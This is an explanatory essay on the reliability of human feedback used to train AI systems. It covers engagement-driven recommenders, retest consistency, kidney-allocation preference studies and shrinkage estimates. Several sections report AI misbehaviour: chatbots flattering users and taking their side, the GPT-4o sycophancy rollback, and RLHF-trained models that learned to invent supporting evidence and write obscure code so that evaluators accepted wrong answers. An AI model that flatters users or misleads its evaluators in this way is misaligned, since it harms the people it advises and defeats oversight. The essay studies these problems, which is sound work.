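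The model divides a user into an impulsive self and a forward-looking self, and treats the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's actual ones. The user goes through a stream of posts or videos. Each item is worth v on average to the forward-looking self until the user has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − q after each item. Viewing an item also means giving up W, the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one without deciding to.

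On average, then, the user gets value from 1/(1 − q) items. After that, the impulsive self keeps the session going for another p/(1 − p) items, which are worth nothing. This gives:

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = v/(1 − q) − W × (average session length)

With invented values of v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the average session lasts 6 items and the net benefit is 10 − 6, or 4. If the platform finds more compulsive content that raises p to 0.8, sessions lengthen to 9 items and the benefit falls to 1. If it instead finds content that holds the user's real interest for longer, raising q to 0.875 while p stays at 0.5, sessions also last 9 items but the benefit rises to 7. At p = 0.9 and the original q, sessions would average 14 items and the benefit would be −4. The forward-looking self would then do better never to open the app, but the platform would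 see engagement climb until the user quit.

A million more sessions would confirm the figure of 9 items, but neither they nor more users of the same kind would show which change had happened. A different sort of evidence would help, such as what people say when asked, or whether they choose to come back, since in the model the forward-looking self makes that decision.

Users can also try to correct the system themselves, though this puts a burden on them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) analyses a user whose forward-looking self decides whether to start on an item but can't control how long the session then lasts. In one example, a user of a music service with autoplay wants calm music for work, but other music keeps them listening longer. If the other music holds the user three times as long, an algorithm that maximises listening time will favour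 calm music only if the user starts on the other music less than a third as often. Occasional lapses do no harm, but a user who starts on the other music half as often as on calm music will end up being offered the other music.

Evidence from real platforms is more mixed than the model might suggest. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets. Among political tweets, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard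 deviations lower. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so engagement conflicted with stated preference only for political tweets, and the conflict was modest.

Stated preferences also have faults. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person said they wanted, anger and partisanship fell. But nearly all the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. This suggests that people may ask for an echo chamber even when they reflect on what they want. The study may have exaggerated this effect, because the pool of tweets was small and the engagement algorithm had picked half of it, so it may have held few civil tweets from opponents.

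A newer study suggests the kind of engagement matters. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the stated values of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values expressed in their feeds. The average rank correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts they followed but −0.15 for the values the algorithm amplified. Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well. Replies matched them much less, and among Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, perhaps because people reply to argue. X has reportedly given predicted replies up to 27 times the weight of predicted likes.

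That would explain the mismatch, but the team did not test it causally. Its data on individual engagement came from 961 events by 149 people, and only 6.8% of engagement events were replies, which would be about 65. In a replication, the negative correlation for amplified values held for Democrats but not for Republicans.

Platforms already collect some of the missing information through surveys. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of the Twitter study, describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many platforms use predicted survey answers in ranking, and that this can improve retention. Comparing two chatbot replies is closer to answering a survey than to scrolling. But raters usually judge within minutes, and the essay student would need to sit the exam to know which reply was better. Developers could fill that gap by collecting feedback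 after people know how things turned out.

### Agreement and flattery

People like some replies because the replies agree with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how such replies affect people who ask for advice about personal conflicts. They first found that, on general requests for advice, eleven language models endorsed what a user had done about 48% more often than human advisers did. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute, although the community had judged every one of these posters to be at fault.

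The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one such post and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot instructed either to support or to criticise them.

In all three experiments, participants who got the flattering replies rated themselves 25% to 62% more in the right and were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or make amends, with the smallest effects in the live chat. They also rated the flattering replies as better. In the live chat, they rated them 0.46 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale and were more inclined to use the chatbot again.

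The study compared a supportive chatbot with a critical one. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same study, the researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may therefore have preferred the supportive chatbot partly because they disliked harsh and possibly unfair condemnation. The researchers had no neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as support. In the live chat, nobody knew who had really been at fault, so some of the apologies that flattery prevented may not have been owed. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm because outsiders agreed about who was wrong, though an apology may benefit the other person more than the rater.

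Many participants seem not to have recognised the flattery, since they described the supportive chatbot as objective or unbiased about as often as the critical one. The results therefore leave open whether people would still prefer flattery once they recognised it. Raters in RLHF usually see two replies side by side, which might make flattery easier to spot, but the experiments did not test this because each participant saw only one kind of reply.

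Asking the same people again would probably produce the same ratings. Recruiting more people would not help either, because the effects persisted when the researchers controlled for age, gender, personality and attitudes to AI. For the same reason, sorting raters by these traits would be unlikely to identify an immune group. Giving raters more information would not necessarily help. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from a person. People trusted the advice less when they thought it came from AI, but it influenced them just as much.

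Information about the dispute itself is more promising. Supportive replies mentioned the other person less often and showed less attention to their point of view. A rater who had read the other person's account, or who had no stake in the quarrel, might rate such replies differently. The Reddit community's verdicts, for example, come from people without a stake, although they reflect that community's norms.

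OpenAI ran into the same problem at a much larger scale. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

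The company's checks before release relied partly on similar evidence. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI's standard evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI presented this as an early assessment, and because it had changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs data. The episode does show that more ratings were not the remedy. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users, according to its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* reports the company's admission that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The fixes OpenAI announced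 included tests for sycophancy and more weight for its testers' judgement, both of which add information that user approval lacks. PRISM-X later also found that training on people's preferences raised sycophancy.

### Mistakes the rater cannot see

Raters who want correct answers can reward them only if they can recognise them, and an answer's wording can make that harder. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) used language models to generate answers of varying assertiveness and complexity, and found that assertiveness distorted how many factual errors people thought they saw. Overall preference scores also under-represented factual accuracy. Asking raters to mark errors instead of giving an overall score therefore doesn't fully solve the problem, since an answer's tone affects that task too.

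Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied what happens when training exploits such weaknesses in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. They trained small language models with RLHF, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training without telling them which was which. Evaluators had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

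Correctness barely improved, but people approved of the outputs more often. The increase was 14.3 percentage points for programs, and 6.0 or 9.4 for questions, depending on the reward model. Evaluators also became worse at their job:

| Task and reward used in training | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
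| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the first row, the evaluators did worse than a coin toss, which would have been wrong about 50% of the time. They accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. The trained models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. In the programming task, the models wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

The conditions made it easy for the models to mislead people, though nobody had asked them to. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, far more than most people can read in three minutes. For programming, the reward simulated human feedback by giving full marks to any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had written about two simple tests per program. The models had around seven billion parameters, so the exact figures are weak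 evidence about current systems.

The programming data allow a rough estimate of how much extra raters would help. Two evaluators' judgements had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, but only 0.49 with whether the program was actually correct. If every rater fits that pattern, the average of n raters has a correlation with the truth of

0.49 / √((1 + 0.63 × (n − 1)) / n)

With five raters this is 0.58. As more raters are added, it approaches a ceiling of 0.49/√0.63, or 0.62. Raters who look for the same easy signs miss the same faults, and when most of them accept a wrong answer, the majority vote is wrong too. Asking one rater the same question again would help even less, unless the rater checked something new the second time.

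More time and better tools should help more, since groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers for the reading task. But time alone may not be enough. The reward model for the first row of the table learned from evaluators with no time limit, and training on it still made wrong answers more convincing. Either those evaluators also missed errors, or the reward model imitated them imperfectly and the training exploited the difference.

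### Wrong beliefs about what the system can do

Raters sometimes judge both what a system did and what they expect it to do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short route along a cliff or a longer, safe one. A rater who thinks the car will learn to drive perfectly prefers the short route. If the car trained on that preference turns out to drive clumsily, it goes off the cliff.

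Suppose the safe route is worth 0, and the cliff route is worth +1 if the car gets through and −1 if it falls. A rater who expects a 90% chance of success values the cliff route at 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. If the real chance is 40%, its value is 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2. The rater wants a safe arrival and reasons correctly, but overestimates how well the car in training can drive.

Dandekar and colleagues build this into the Bradley-Terry model, the usual formula for choices. They keep its logistic curve but replace each option's reward with the sum of its *advantages*, which measure how much better each action is than the system's average behaviour in the same situation. The rater calculates these advantages for the system they imagine. The ideal belief is whichever one leads to the best system that training on the available comparisons could produce, rather than a belief about the system as it is now.

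The team simulated this in a grid of 49 squares with a goal worth 200 points and two cliff squares that cost 200. The trained agent took a random action some fraction of the time, and the simulated rater assumed some such fraction, right or wrong. Each cell gives the agent's average return:

| Random actions the rater assumes | Agent: 0% | Agent: 10% | Agent: 30% | Agent: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
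| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the agent that acted randomly 10% of the time, where a rater who assumed the agent was perfect did better than one who knew the truth. For the two agents that acted randomly more often, a correct belief beat assuming perfection by only 0.37 and 1.09 points. Wrong beliefs did the most damage when raters underestimated a capable agent.

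To find out whether real raters behave this way, the researchers showed people pairs of videos from a driving simulator. Both videos showed legal driving, but one was faster and left less room for error. Some participants had first watched the car drive well, some had watched it crash, and some had seen neither. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious driving more often than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small.

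Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no introductory video. The analysis covered only 138 of the 259 participants, after attention checks and some random removals to equalise the groups. It also included only answers given with extreme confidence. Watching a crash may make people more cautious about driving in general, whatever they think of a particular car. The study is reasonable evidence that what raters see beforehand affects their choices, but weaker evidence that it does so by changing their beliefs about the system's abilities.

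A rater with a wrong belief will repeat the same choice until the belief changes, so asking again does not help. Adding raters would help if some were too optimistic and others too pessimistic, because their errors would partly cancel, but not if everyone had seen the same impressive demonstration. Unlike a taste for flattery, a false belief about a system can be corrected directly by the developer. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about known limitations, or collecting feedback in rounds and showing raters the system's latest behaviour before each one. They warn that raters may need technical knowledge to use this information, and the developer has to predict how capable the system will be after training.

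## Asking the same question twice to measure consistency

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Their disagreement on the other 27% could come from random errors or from steady differences of opinion, and asking the same people the same questions again would help to tell the two apart. The contractors would contradict their own earlier answers about 27% of the time if they differed only through random errors, and never if they differed only in their settled opinions.

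Researchers rarely ask annotators the same question twice to measure their consistency. For *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves.

### Designing a retest

To estimate the error rate of a whole dataset, a developer should pick the items to repeat at random from that dataset. Abercrombie and colleagues chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the 74.2% self-agreement they found after two weeks probably understates consistency on ordinary texts. If the aim is to learn where people are inconsistent, the repeats should include both easy and hard items. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney,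 in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated three easy pairs, on which they expected nearly everyone to agree, and three hard pairs, on which they expected people to disagree. In the larger of their two experiments, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on the hard ones.

The precision of a measured reversal rate depends on the number of repeated comparisons. If people reverse 32% of 75 repeated comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 43%. Measuring a reversal rate of 18% to within three percentage points takes about 630 repeated comparisons, or more if each person contributes many of them.

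The gap between the two occasions should be long enough for raters to forget their first answers but short enough that they have little reason to change their minds. Most of the 56 papers that gave enough detail had repeated items within a single session, when people may remember their first answers. Two older studies in the review found that consistency fell as the gap grew, one over minutes to days and the other over one week to a month. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, therefore waited at least two weeks before asking people again whether 96 short texts were hateful. They saw no further decline between two and eight weeks, though they had little data on the longer gaps. Two weeks is a reasonable default for short texts, but people may remember a striking chatbot reply for longer.

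When raters answer a question again, they should see the same replies in a different arrangement, mixed with new items, and should not see their earlier answers. Boerstler and colleagues switched which patient appeared on the left and shuffled the order of the facts about each one. Switching sides also reveals people who always click on the left, because their choices reverse when the question is repeated.

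Rewording a repeated question makes the earlier answer harder to remember, but it can also change what is being asked. This is one problem with the inconsistency rates that Ghafouri and colleagues calculated from near-repeats. A developer can keep the original wording for a random half of the repeats and reword the rest. Any extra reversals among the reworded repeats then measure the effect of the wording. The hate speech experiment did something similar with translation, switching half the repeated texts between English and German for the second showing. People gave the same label 76.9% of the time when the language changed and 72.3% when it didn't, so translation did not make them less consistent.

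Attention checks are questions with only one defensible answer. Boerstler and colleagues included patients who would lose years of life from a transplant, and discarded any session in which a participant chose such a patient. In the hate speech experiment, 22 of the 28 people who finished both rounds labelled every clear-cut example correctly, and the researchers analysed only those 22. The checks should be separate from the repeated items, since removing people for contradicting themselves would remove the inconsistency that the retest measures.

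Dropouts are harder to correct for. Boerstler and colleagues recruited 82 people for their larger experiment, but only 52 answered at least half the questions. People who keep coming back are probably more conscientious than those who leave, in which case a retest underestimates inconsistency.

### Measures of agreement

*Percentage agreement* is the share of repeated questions that get the same answer both times. In the hate speech experiment it was 74.5%, but people who labelled texts at random would also repeat many of their labels by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

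kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is each label's share of the items in the first round multiplied by its share in the second, summed over all labels. Abercrombie and colleagues report a kappa of 0.49 for hate speech, which implies a chance agreement of 50%, since (0.745 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) is 0.49.

A rater can repeat a high percentage of their labels and still have a low kappa when one label is much more common than the others. If a rater calls 90% of texts harmless in each round, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. Repeating 90% of the labels then gives a kappa of only 0.44. This problem doesn't arise when raters choose between two replies shown in random order, because chance agreement is close to 50%.

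Scores need another measure, because a change from 70 to 72 is hardly a contradiction. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. For one rater scoring many replies, it is

intraclass correlation = ω² / (ω² + σ²)

where ω² is the variance of the rater's settled scores across replies and σ² is the variance of the error of the occasion, as in the additive model. The settled part cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so half the average squared difference between the two scores gives an estimate of σ².

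If the settled scores have a standard deviation of 20 and the errors have one of 10, the intraclass correlation is 400/(400 + 100), or 0.8. If the replies were more alike and the settled scores had a standard deviation of 5, the same rater's intraclass correlation would be 25/(25 + 100), or 0.2. A low value can therefore result from replies that barely differ rather than from an erratic rater. If a rater marks everything 10 points lower the second time, an ordinary correlation doesn't reflect the drop, but the absolute-agreement version of the intraclass correlation counts it as error.

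### From reversals to an error rate

Suppose a rater has a usual answer to a question with two options and departs from it with probability e each time, independently. The two answers differ if the rater departs only the first time, which has probability e(1 − e), or only the second time, which has the same probability. So

probability of a reversal = 2e(1 − e)

With e at 10%, this is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. The reversal rate is nearly double the error rate because an error on either occasion can cause a reversal. To work backwards from an observed reversal rate r, solve for e:

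e = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

The formula can't produce a reversal rate above 50%, so a higher rate suggests some other problem. One person in the hate speech experiment changed 80% of their labels between rounds, far more than random clicking would, despite passing all the attention checks. Perhaps they applied a strict definition of hate in one round and a loose one in the other.

The calculation also assumes the same error rate for every question. A reversal rate of 18% could equally come from raters who answer 36% of questions at random and the rest consistently, since half of the random answers would change the second time. More repeats would distinguish the two cases, because in the second case the reversals would keep occurring on the same questions. But they would not reveal a preference on those questions if the raters have none.

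Raters who remember their first answers look more reliable than they are, because repeating a remembered mistake counts as agreement. If a rater with error rate e remembers and repeats the first answer with probability m, the reversal rate falls from 2e(1 − e) to (1 − m) × 2e(1 − e). With a true error rate of 10% and half the answers remembered, only 9% of answers reverse, and the formula that ignores memory gives an error rate of just under 5%.

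*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retested ten people after three days, and they preferred the same response again in 68% of comparisons. This implies an error rate of 20% if all the other cases were reversals, but some may not have been, because raters could also call two responses about the same. People were more consistent when they had first called one response much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%), though with so few comparisons, that difference could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless used only the strong preferences to train and test their reward model, which gives cleaner data but leaves out the close cases.

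### The kidney-allocation study

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version of the kidney experiment, with five sessions about two days apart. In each session, participants made 60 choices between two hypothetical patients described by eight features, including the years of life they would gain, their dependants, their drinking and any past violent crimes. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five.

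Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. In the two easiest pairs, one patient had a single feature in their favour and the other had seven. For example, one patient would gain 15 years of life, compared with 10 for the other, but had spent less time on the waiting list, had committed two crimes and compared worse on every other feature. In the hardest pairs, each patient had four features in their favour.

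The researchers defined *response stability* as the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that matched that person's more frequent choice. On average, 6% to 20% of answers differed from that choice, and they differed more often on pairs that involved more trade-offs.

These figures correspond to e, not to the reversal rate. If everyone had the same error rate, departures of 6% and 20% would mean that two answers to the same question differ about 11% and 32% of the time. The measure also understates how often erratic people err, because it treats whichever answer they gave more often as their usual one. Over three sessions, someone choosing at random would depart from their more frequent choice in about 34% of answers, rather than 50%.

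*Model stability* measures how consistently people weigh the features from one session to another. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's 60 choices in each session, then used the models from different sessions to predict choices between 10,000 random pairs of patients. Model stability is how much those predictions agree, with a correction for chance like kappa's. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12).

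Splitting participants at the median on both measures gave four categories:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Model from session to session | People | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features, and increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more features, then simplified in the same way |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
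| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and changed their weights considerably |

The categories are less sharply separated than they appear in the table. The researchers added up model stability over successive sessions, so a person with five sessions could score higher than an equally steady person with three. Noisy answers also change the fitted weights even if the person's values stay the same. That may be why the two kinds of stability were strongly correlated (0.65), and why most people fell into the first or last category.

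Keswani and colleagues then trained a small neural network for each person on 80% of that person's choices and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. A language model fine-tuned on everyone's choices together had a smaller gap of 5 percentage points, but it did worse than the personal models in every category.

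The gap of 0.16 may overstate how badly the personal models misjudged the unstable participants' preferences, because even a model that knew a person's usual answers perfectly would be wrong each time the person departed from them. If someone departs from their usual answers 20% of the time, a model that always predicts those answers will have an error rate of at least 20% on average. Testing the model against each person's most frequent answer to a repeated pair would give a fairer estimate of what it had learned.

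### Noise or a change of mind

If a changed answer is noise, averaging it with the person's other answers brings the estimate closer to what they prefer. If the person has changed their mind, averaging mixes their current view with one they no longer hold, so the later answer should count for more. Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes they observed were not just noise, because people changed their answers more often when they found a pair difficult, weighed more features or took longer to decide.

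But random noise could also make people less consistent on harder questions. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone whose scores for two patients differ by 2 picks the lower-scoring one 12% of the time, and this rises to 38% when the difference is 0.5, even though their values stay constant. The evidence rules out errors that are equally likely on every question, such as misclicks, but not small random shifts in how someone weighs the facts.

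Boerstler and colleagues provide further evidence against misclicks as an explanation for inconsistent answers. In their larger experiment, each choice opened a window that asked participants to confirm it or go back. They went back less than 2% of the time, though some may have confirmed without reading. Haste is also an unlikely explanation, because on the hard pairs people took a median of 8 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 6 seconds when they didn't.

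The order of the answers can help distinguish noise from a change of mind. Suppose one participant chooses patient A seven times and then patient B three times, while another also chooses B three times but at scattered points. Both have a response stability of 70%. Three B answers placed at random among the ten would all come last only once in 120 cases, so the first participant has probably changed their mind. A real change should also carry over to other questions. For example, someone who has stopped caring about alcohol should change their answers on other pairs where drinking was decisive.

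A lasting change of mind makes old answers a worse guide than recent ones, while constant random noise does not. Among participants who were unstable on both measures, the personal models' errors rose with the number of questions since training in three of four tests. The increase was small. In one regression, the error rate of models trained on the first session rose by about 1.2 percentage points each time the number of questions since training nearly tripled. Growing fatigue could have the same effect by making later answers noisier.

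Even a clear trend in someone's choices may not reflect a change of mind that an AI system should follow. The participants with stable answers relied on fewer features over the sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and taken a shortcut. At the end, they rated more features as important than their choices suggested, which fits a shortcut better. However, two other comparisons between what people said and what they chose showed no clear difference between the categories. A developer could look for fatigue by comparing the start and end of each session, since a tired person should consider more features again after a break, while someone who has settled on a simpler rule should keep using it.

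Choices alone may not settle this, and Keswani and colleagues call for data on people's reasons as well. Explanations can also be unreliable, since people readily justified chatbot replies they had never chosen. Another option is to show people both their answers and ask which they stand by. Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *(De)Noise*, tested a related idea with 643 people who had estimated the prices of New York apartments. Some reviewed their estimates one at a time. Others reviewed pairs of apartments that they had ranked differently from most people, and they revised more of their estimates and became more accurate. Kidney allocation has no equivalent of a listed price to check answers against, and choosing pairs this way could push people towards the majority view. Choosing pairs on which a person's own answers conflict would avoid that.

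### Agreement with oneself and with others

If all raters had the same view and differed only through independent errors, they would agree with each other as often as with themselves. In practice they agree with themselves more, but the gap can be small:

| Task | Time until retest | Agreement with oneself | Agreement with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (22 people) | 2 to 8 weeks | 74.5% | 64.2% |
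| Four language tasks (16 people) | 2 weeks | 74.2% | 66.7% |
| Social influence (25 people) | About 2 to 4 weeks | 0.442 | 0.319, then 0.327 |

The first two rows come from the two studies by Abercrombie and colleagues. The hate speech figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement reflects different views. People changed 25.5% of their labels, which implies an error rate of 15%. Let d be the share of texts on which two people's usual labels differ. They give different labels when their usual labels differ and neither or both depart from them, or when their usual labels match and exactly one of them departs:

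0.358 = d × (1 − 0.255) + (1 − d) × 0.255

Solving this gives a d of about 21%, so two people's settled views may have differed on only about a fifth of texts, even though their answers differed on nearly 36%. The estimate assumes the same error rate for every person and text. It also counts any change of mind between rounds as error, although such a change can't explain disagreement within a round.

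The last row of the table comes from *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-five people looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others, then the first 30 again. The figures are values of Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and can give partial credit when two sets of labels overlap. The people the researchers classed as experts in psychology, communication or education matched their own earlier labels more closely than the non-experts did (0.514 against 0.394).

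Markiewicz and colleagues interpret some of the changes as learning. Annotators became faster and more confident, and often replaced a broad label, such as "liking", with a more specific one. Language models also did slightly better when the researchers gave them the later labels as examples. With 30 examples, the overlap between the models' and annotators' labels rose from 0.521 to 0.536.

That is weak evidence that the later labels were more correct, because the same annotators produced the test labels between the two rounds, after a session that clarified the task. The later labels may simply have matched the habits the group had formed by then. Labels from experts who had taken no part in the annotation would be a better test.

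*Consistency is Key* proposes considering people's agreement with themselves alongside their agreement with others. If people agree with themselves but not with others, they probably hold different views. If they agree with neither, the item may be ambiguous or the annotation poor. The researchers tried to confirm this by having two colleagues classify the texts as straightforward, subjective or ambiguous, but the colleagues often disagreed, and the final classifications had no significant relationship with the agreement figures. Low self-agreement can therefore flag a question for closer inspection, but it does not show what is wrong with it.

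### Consistent answers that are wrong

A retest measures only how often a rater departs from their usual answer, so it misses errors in the usual answer itself. Suppose a rater's usual answer favours the worse reply on 30% of questions, perhaps because that reply is longer, and the rater departs from it 10% of the time. The rater will reverse 18% of their answers on a retest, which correctly implies the 10% departure rate. But they will pick the worse reply 34% of the time (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1).

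Consistency limits how valid a single judgement can be. If errors are independent, the correlation between a measurement and the truth can't exceed the square root of the correlation between two repeats. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite research in which pathologists' assessments of the same biopsy at different times had a correlation of 0.61. By this rule, their correlation with the true diagnosis could be at most 0.78, and it could be far lower.

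Choosing raters for their consistency can be a mistake. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared one expert with three families of language models. The expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the role of each, in three rounds held five weeks to ten months apart. Although the expert had designed the labelling scheme, the expert's labels had a kappa of only 0.17 to 0.29 between rounds. The models reached 0.50 to 0.85, partly because their repeats were almost immediate. The task had no correct labels, and Shvets warns that stable answers are not evidence of understanding.

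The kidney study shows a similar risk with human raters. Its most consistent participants relied on the fewest features, so a system trained only on their answers would ignore much of what other people considered when deciding who should get the kidney.

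## Learning one person's preferences from many interactions

Averaging a person's answers to the same question, asked several times, gives a better estimate of what they usually prefer. How much this helps depends on how noisy each answer is and how many there are, and datasets such as PRISM have very few for most people.

### Averaging one person's answers

The *Spearman-Brown formula*, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the reliability of an average. If a single answer has reliability r, then for k answers

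reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula follows from the intraclass correlation, ω²/(ω² + σ²), which is the settled variance divided by the total variance. Averaging k independent answers divides σ² by k, which gives ω²/(ω² + σ²/k), and this rearranges to the formula.

If a rater's settled scores have a standard deviation of 5 and their errors have a standard deviation of 10, the reliability of a single score, r, is 0.2. Averaging four scores per reply raises the reliability to 0.8/1.6, or 0.5, and averaging sixteen raises it to 3.2/4, or 0.8. The first three extra scores therefore add 0.3 to the reliability, the same amount as the next twelve.

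Those figures are for independent errors. Suppose instead that half of the error variance comes from errors that last all day, perhaps because the rater remembers a first impression of each reply. Four answers on one day would then have a reliability of 25/(25 + 50 + 12.5), or 0.29, and even unlimited answers that day could not raise it above 25/75, or 0.33. Four answers, each on a different day, would still reach 0.5.

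An experiment by the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler supports spacing the questions out. In 2008 they asked people general knowledge questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later asked them, without warning, to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Steegen et al. (2014) describe this as the wisdom of crowds within one individual. Vul and Pashler estimated that a second guess made immediately was worth about a tenth as much as a guess from another person, while one made three weeks later was worth about a third as much.

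The second figure gives a rough estimate of where the errors came from. In the additive model, averaging two independent guesses by one person reduces the squared error by σ²/2, while averaging guesses by two people reduces it by (τ² + σ²)/2, where τ² is the variance of stable differences between people. If the first reduction is a third of the second, τ² is twice σ². About two thirds of the error that differed between people would then be stable, and repeating the question to the same person would not remove it. In a question of taste, that stable part would be the preference to learn rather than an error.

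Studies of film ratings come closer to measuring taste. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, had people rate the same films on several occasions. Two ratings of the same film typically differed by 0.56 to 0.82 stars, depending on which ratings they compared. In *Rate it again* (2009), they and Nava Tintarev used second ratings to clean the data before training a recommender. This improved its predictions considerably, and in some circumstances a second rating of one film helped more than a first rating of another.

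Asking a person to rate an item twice can still miss some of the variation in their ratings. In *Computational Approaches to Access Probabilistic Population Codes for Higher Cognition and Decision-Making* (Jasberg and Sizov, 2019), 67 people rated five film and television trailers in five consecutive rounds, with other trailers in between as distractions. People gave a trailer the same rating all five times in only 35% of cases, two different ratings in 50%, and three or more in 15%.

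As in the kidney study, people's inconsistency limits how accurate any prediction can appear. Recommender-system researchers call this limit the *magic barrier*. If a system predicted everyone's settled ratings perfectly, its typical error would be half as large when tested against the average of four independent ratings as when tested against a single rating. Testing against averages therefore makes it easier to tell a good model from a mediocre one.

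### Combining a person's answers with the group's

When someone has given only a few answers, other people's answers are useful too. Suppose a subgroup gives hedged replies an average score of 60, and one of its members has scored four hedged replies at an average of 40. The low average could reflect the person's taste or a few careless scores. A *shrinkage estimate* takes a weighted average of the two figures:

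estimate = w × (the person's own mean) + (1 − w) × (the group's mean)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/k)

If personal differences within the subgroup have a standard deviation of 10 and errors have a standard deviation of 20, then τ² is 100 and σ² is 400. With four scores, σ²/k is also 100, so w is 0.5 and the estimate is 50. With a single score of 40, w would be 0.2 and the estimate would be 56. With 36 scores averaging 40, w would be 0.9 and the estimate would be 42.

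This choice of w minimises the expected squared error, which is w²σ²/k + (1 − w)²τ² if the group's mean is known and the errors average to zero. The first term comes from noise in the person's own answers, and the second from treating the person as more typical than they are. In the example, using only the person's mean or only the group's mean gives an expected squared error of 100, while the mixture gives 50.

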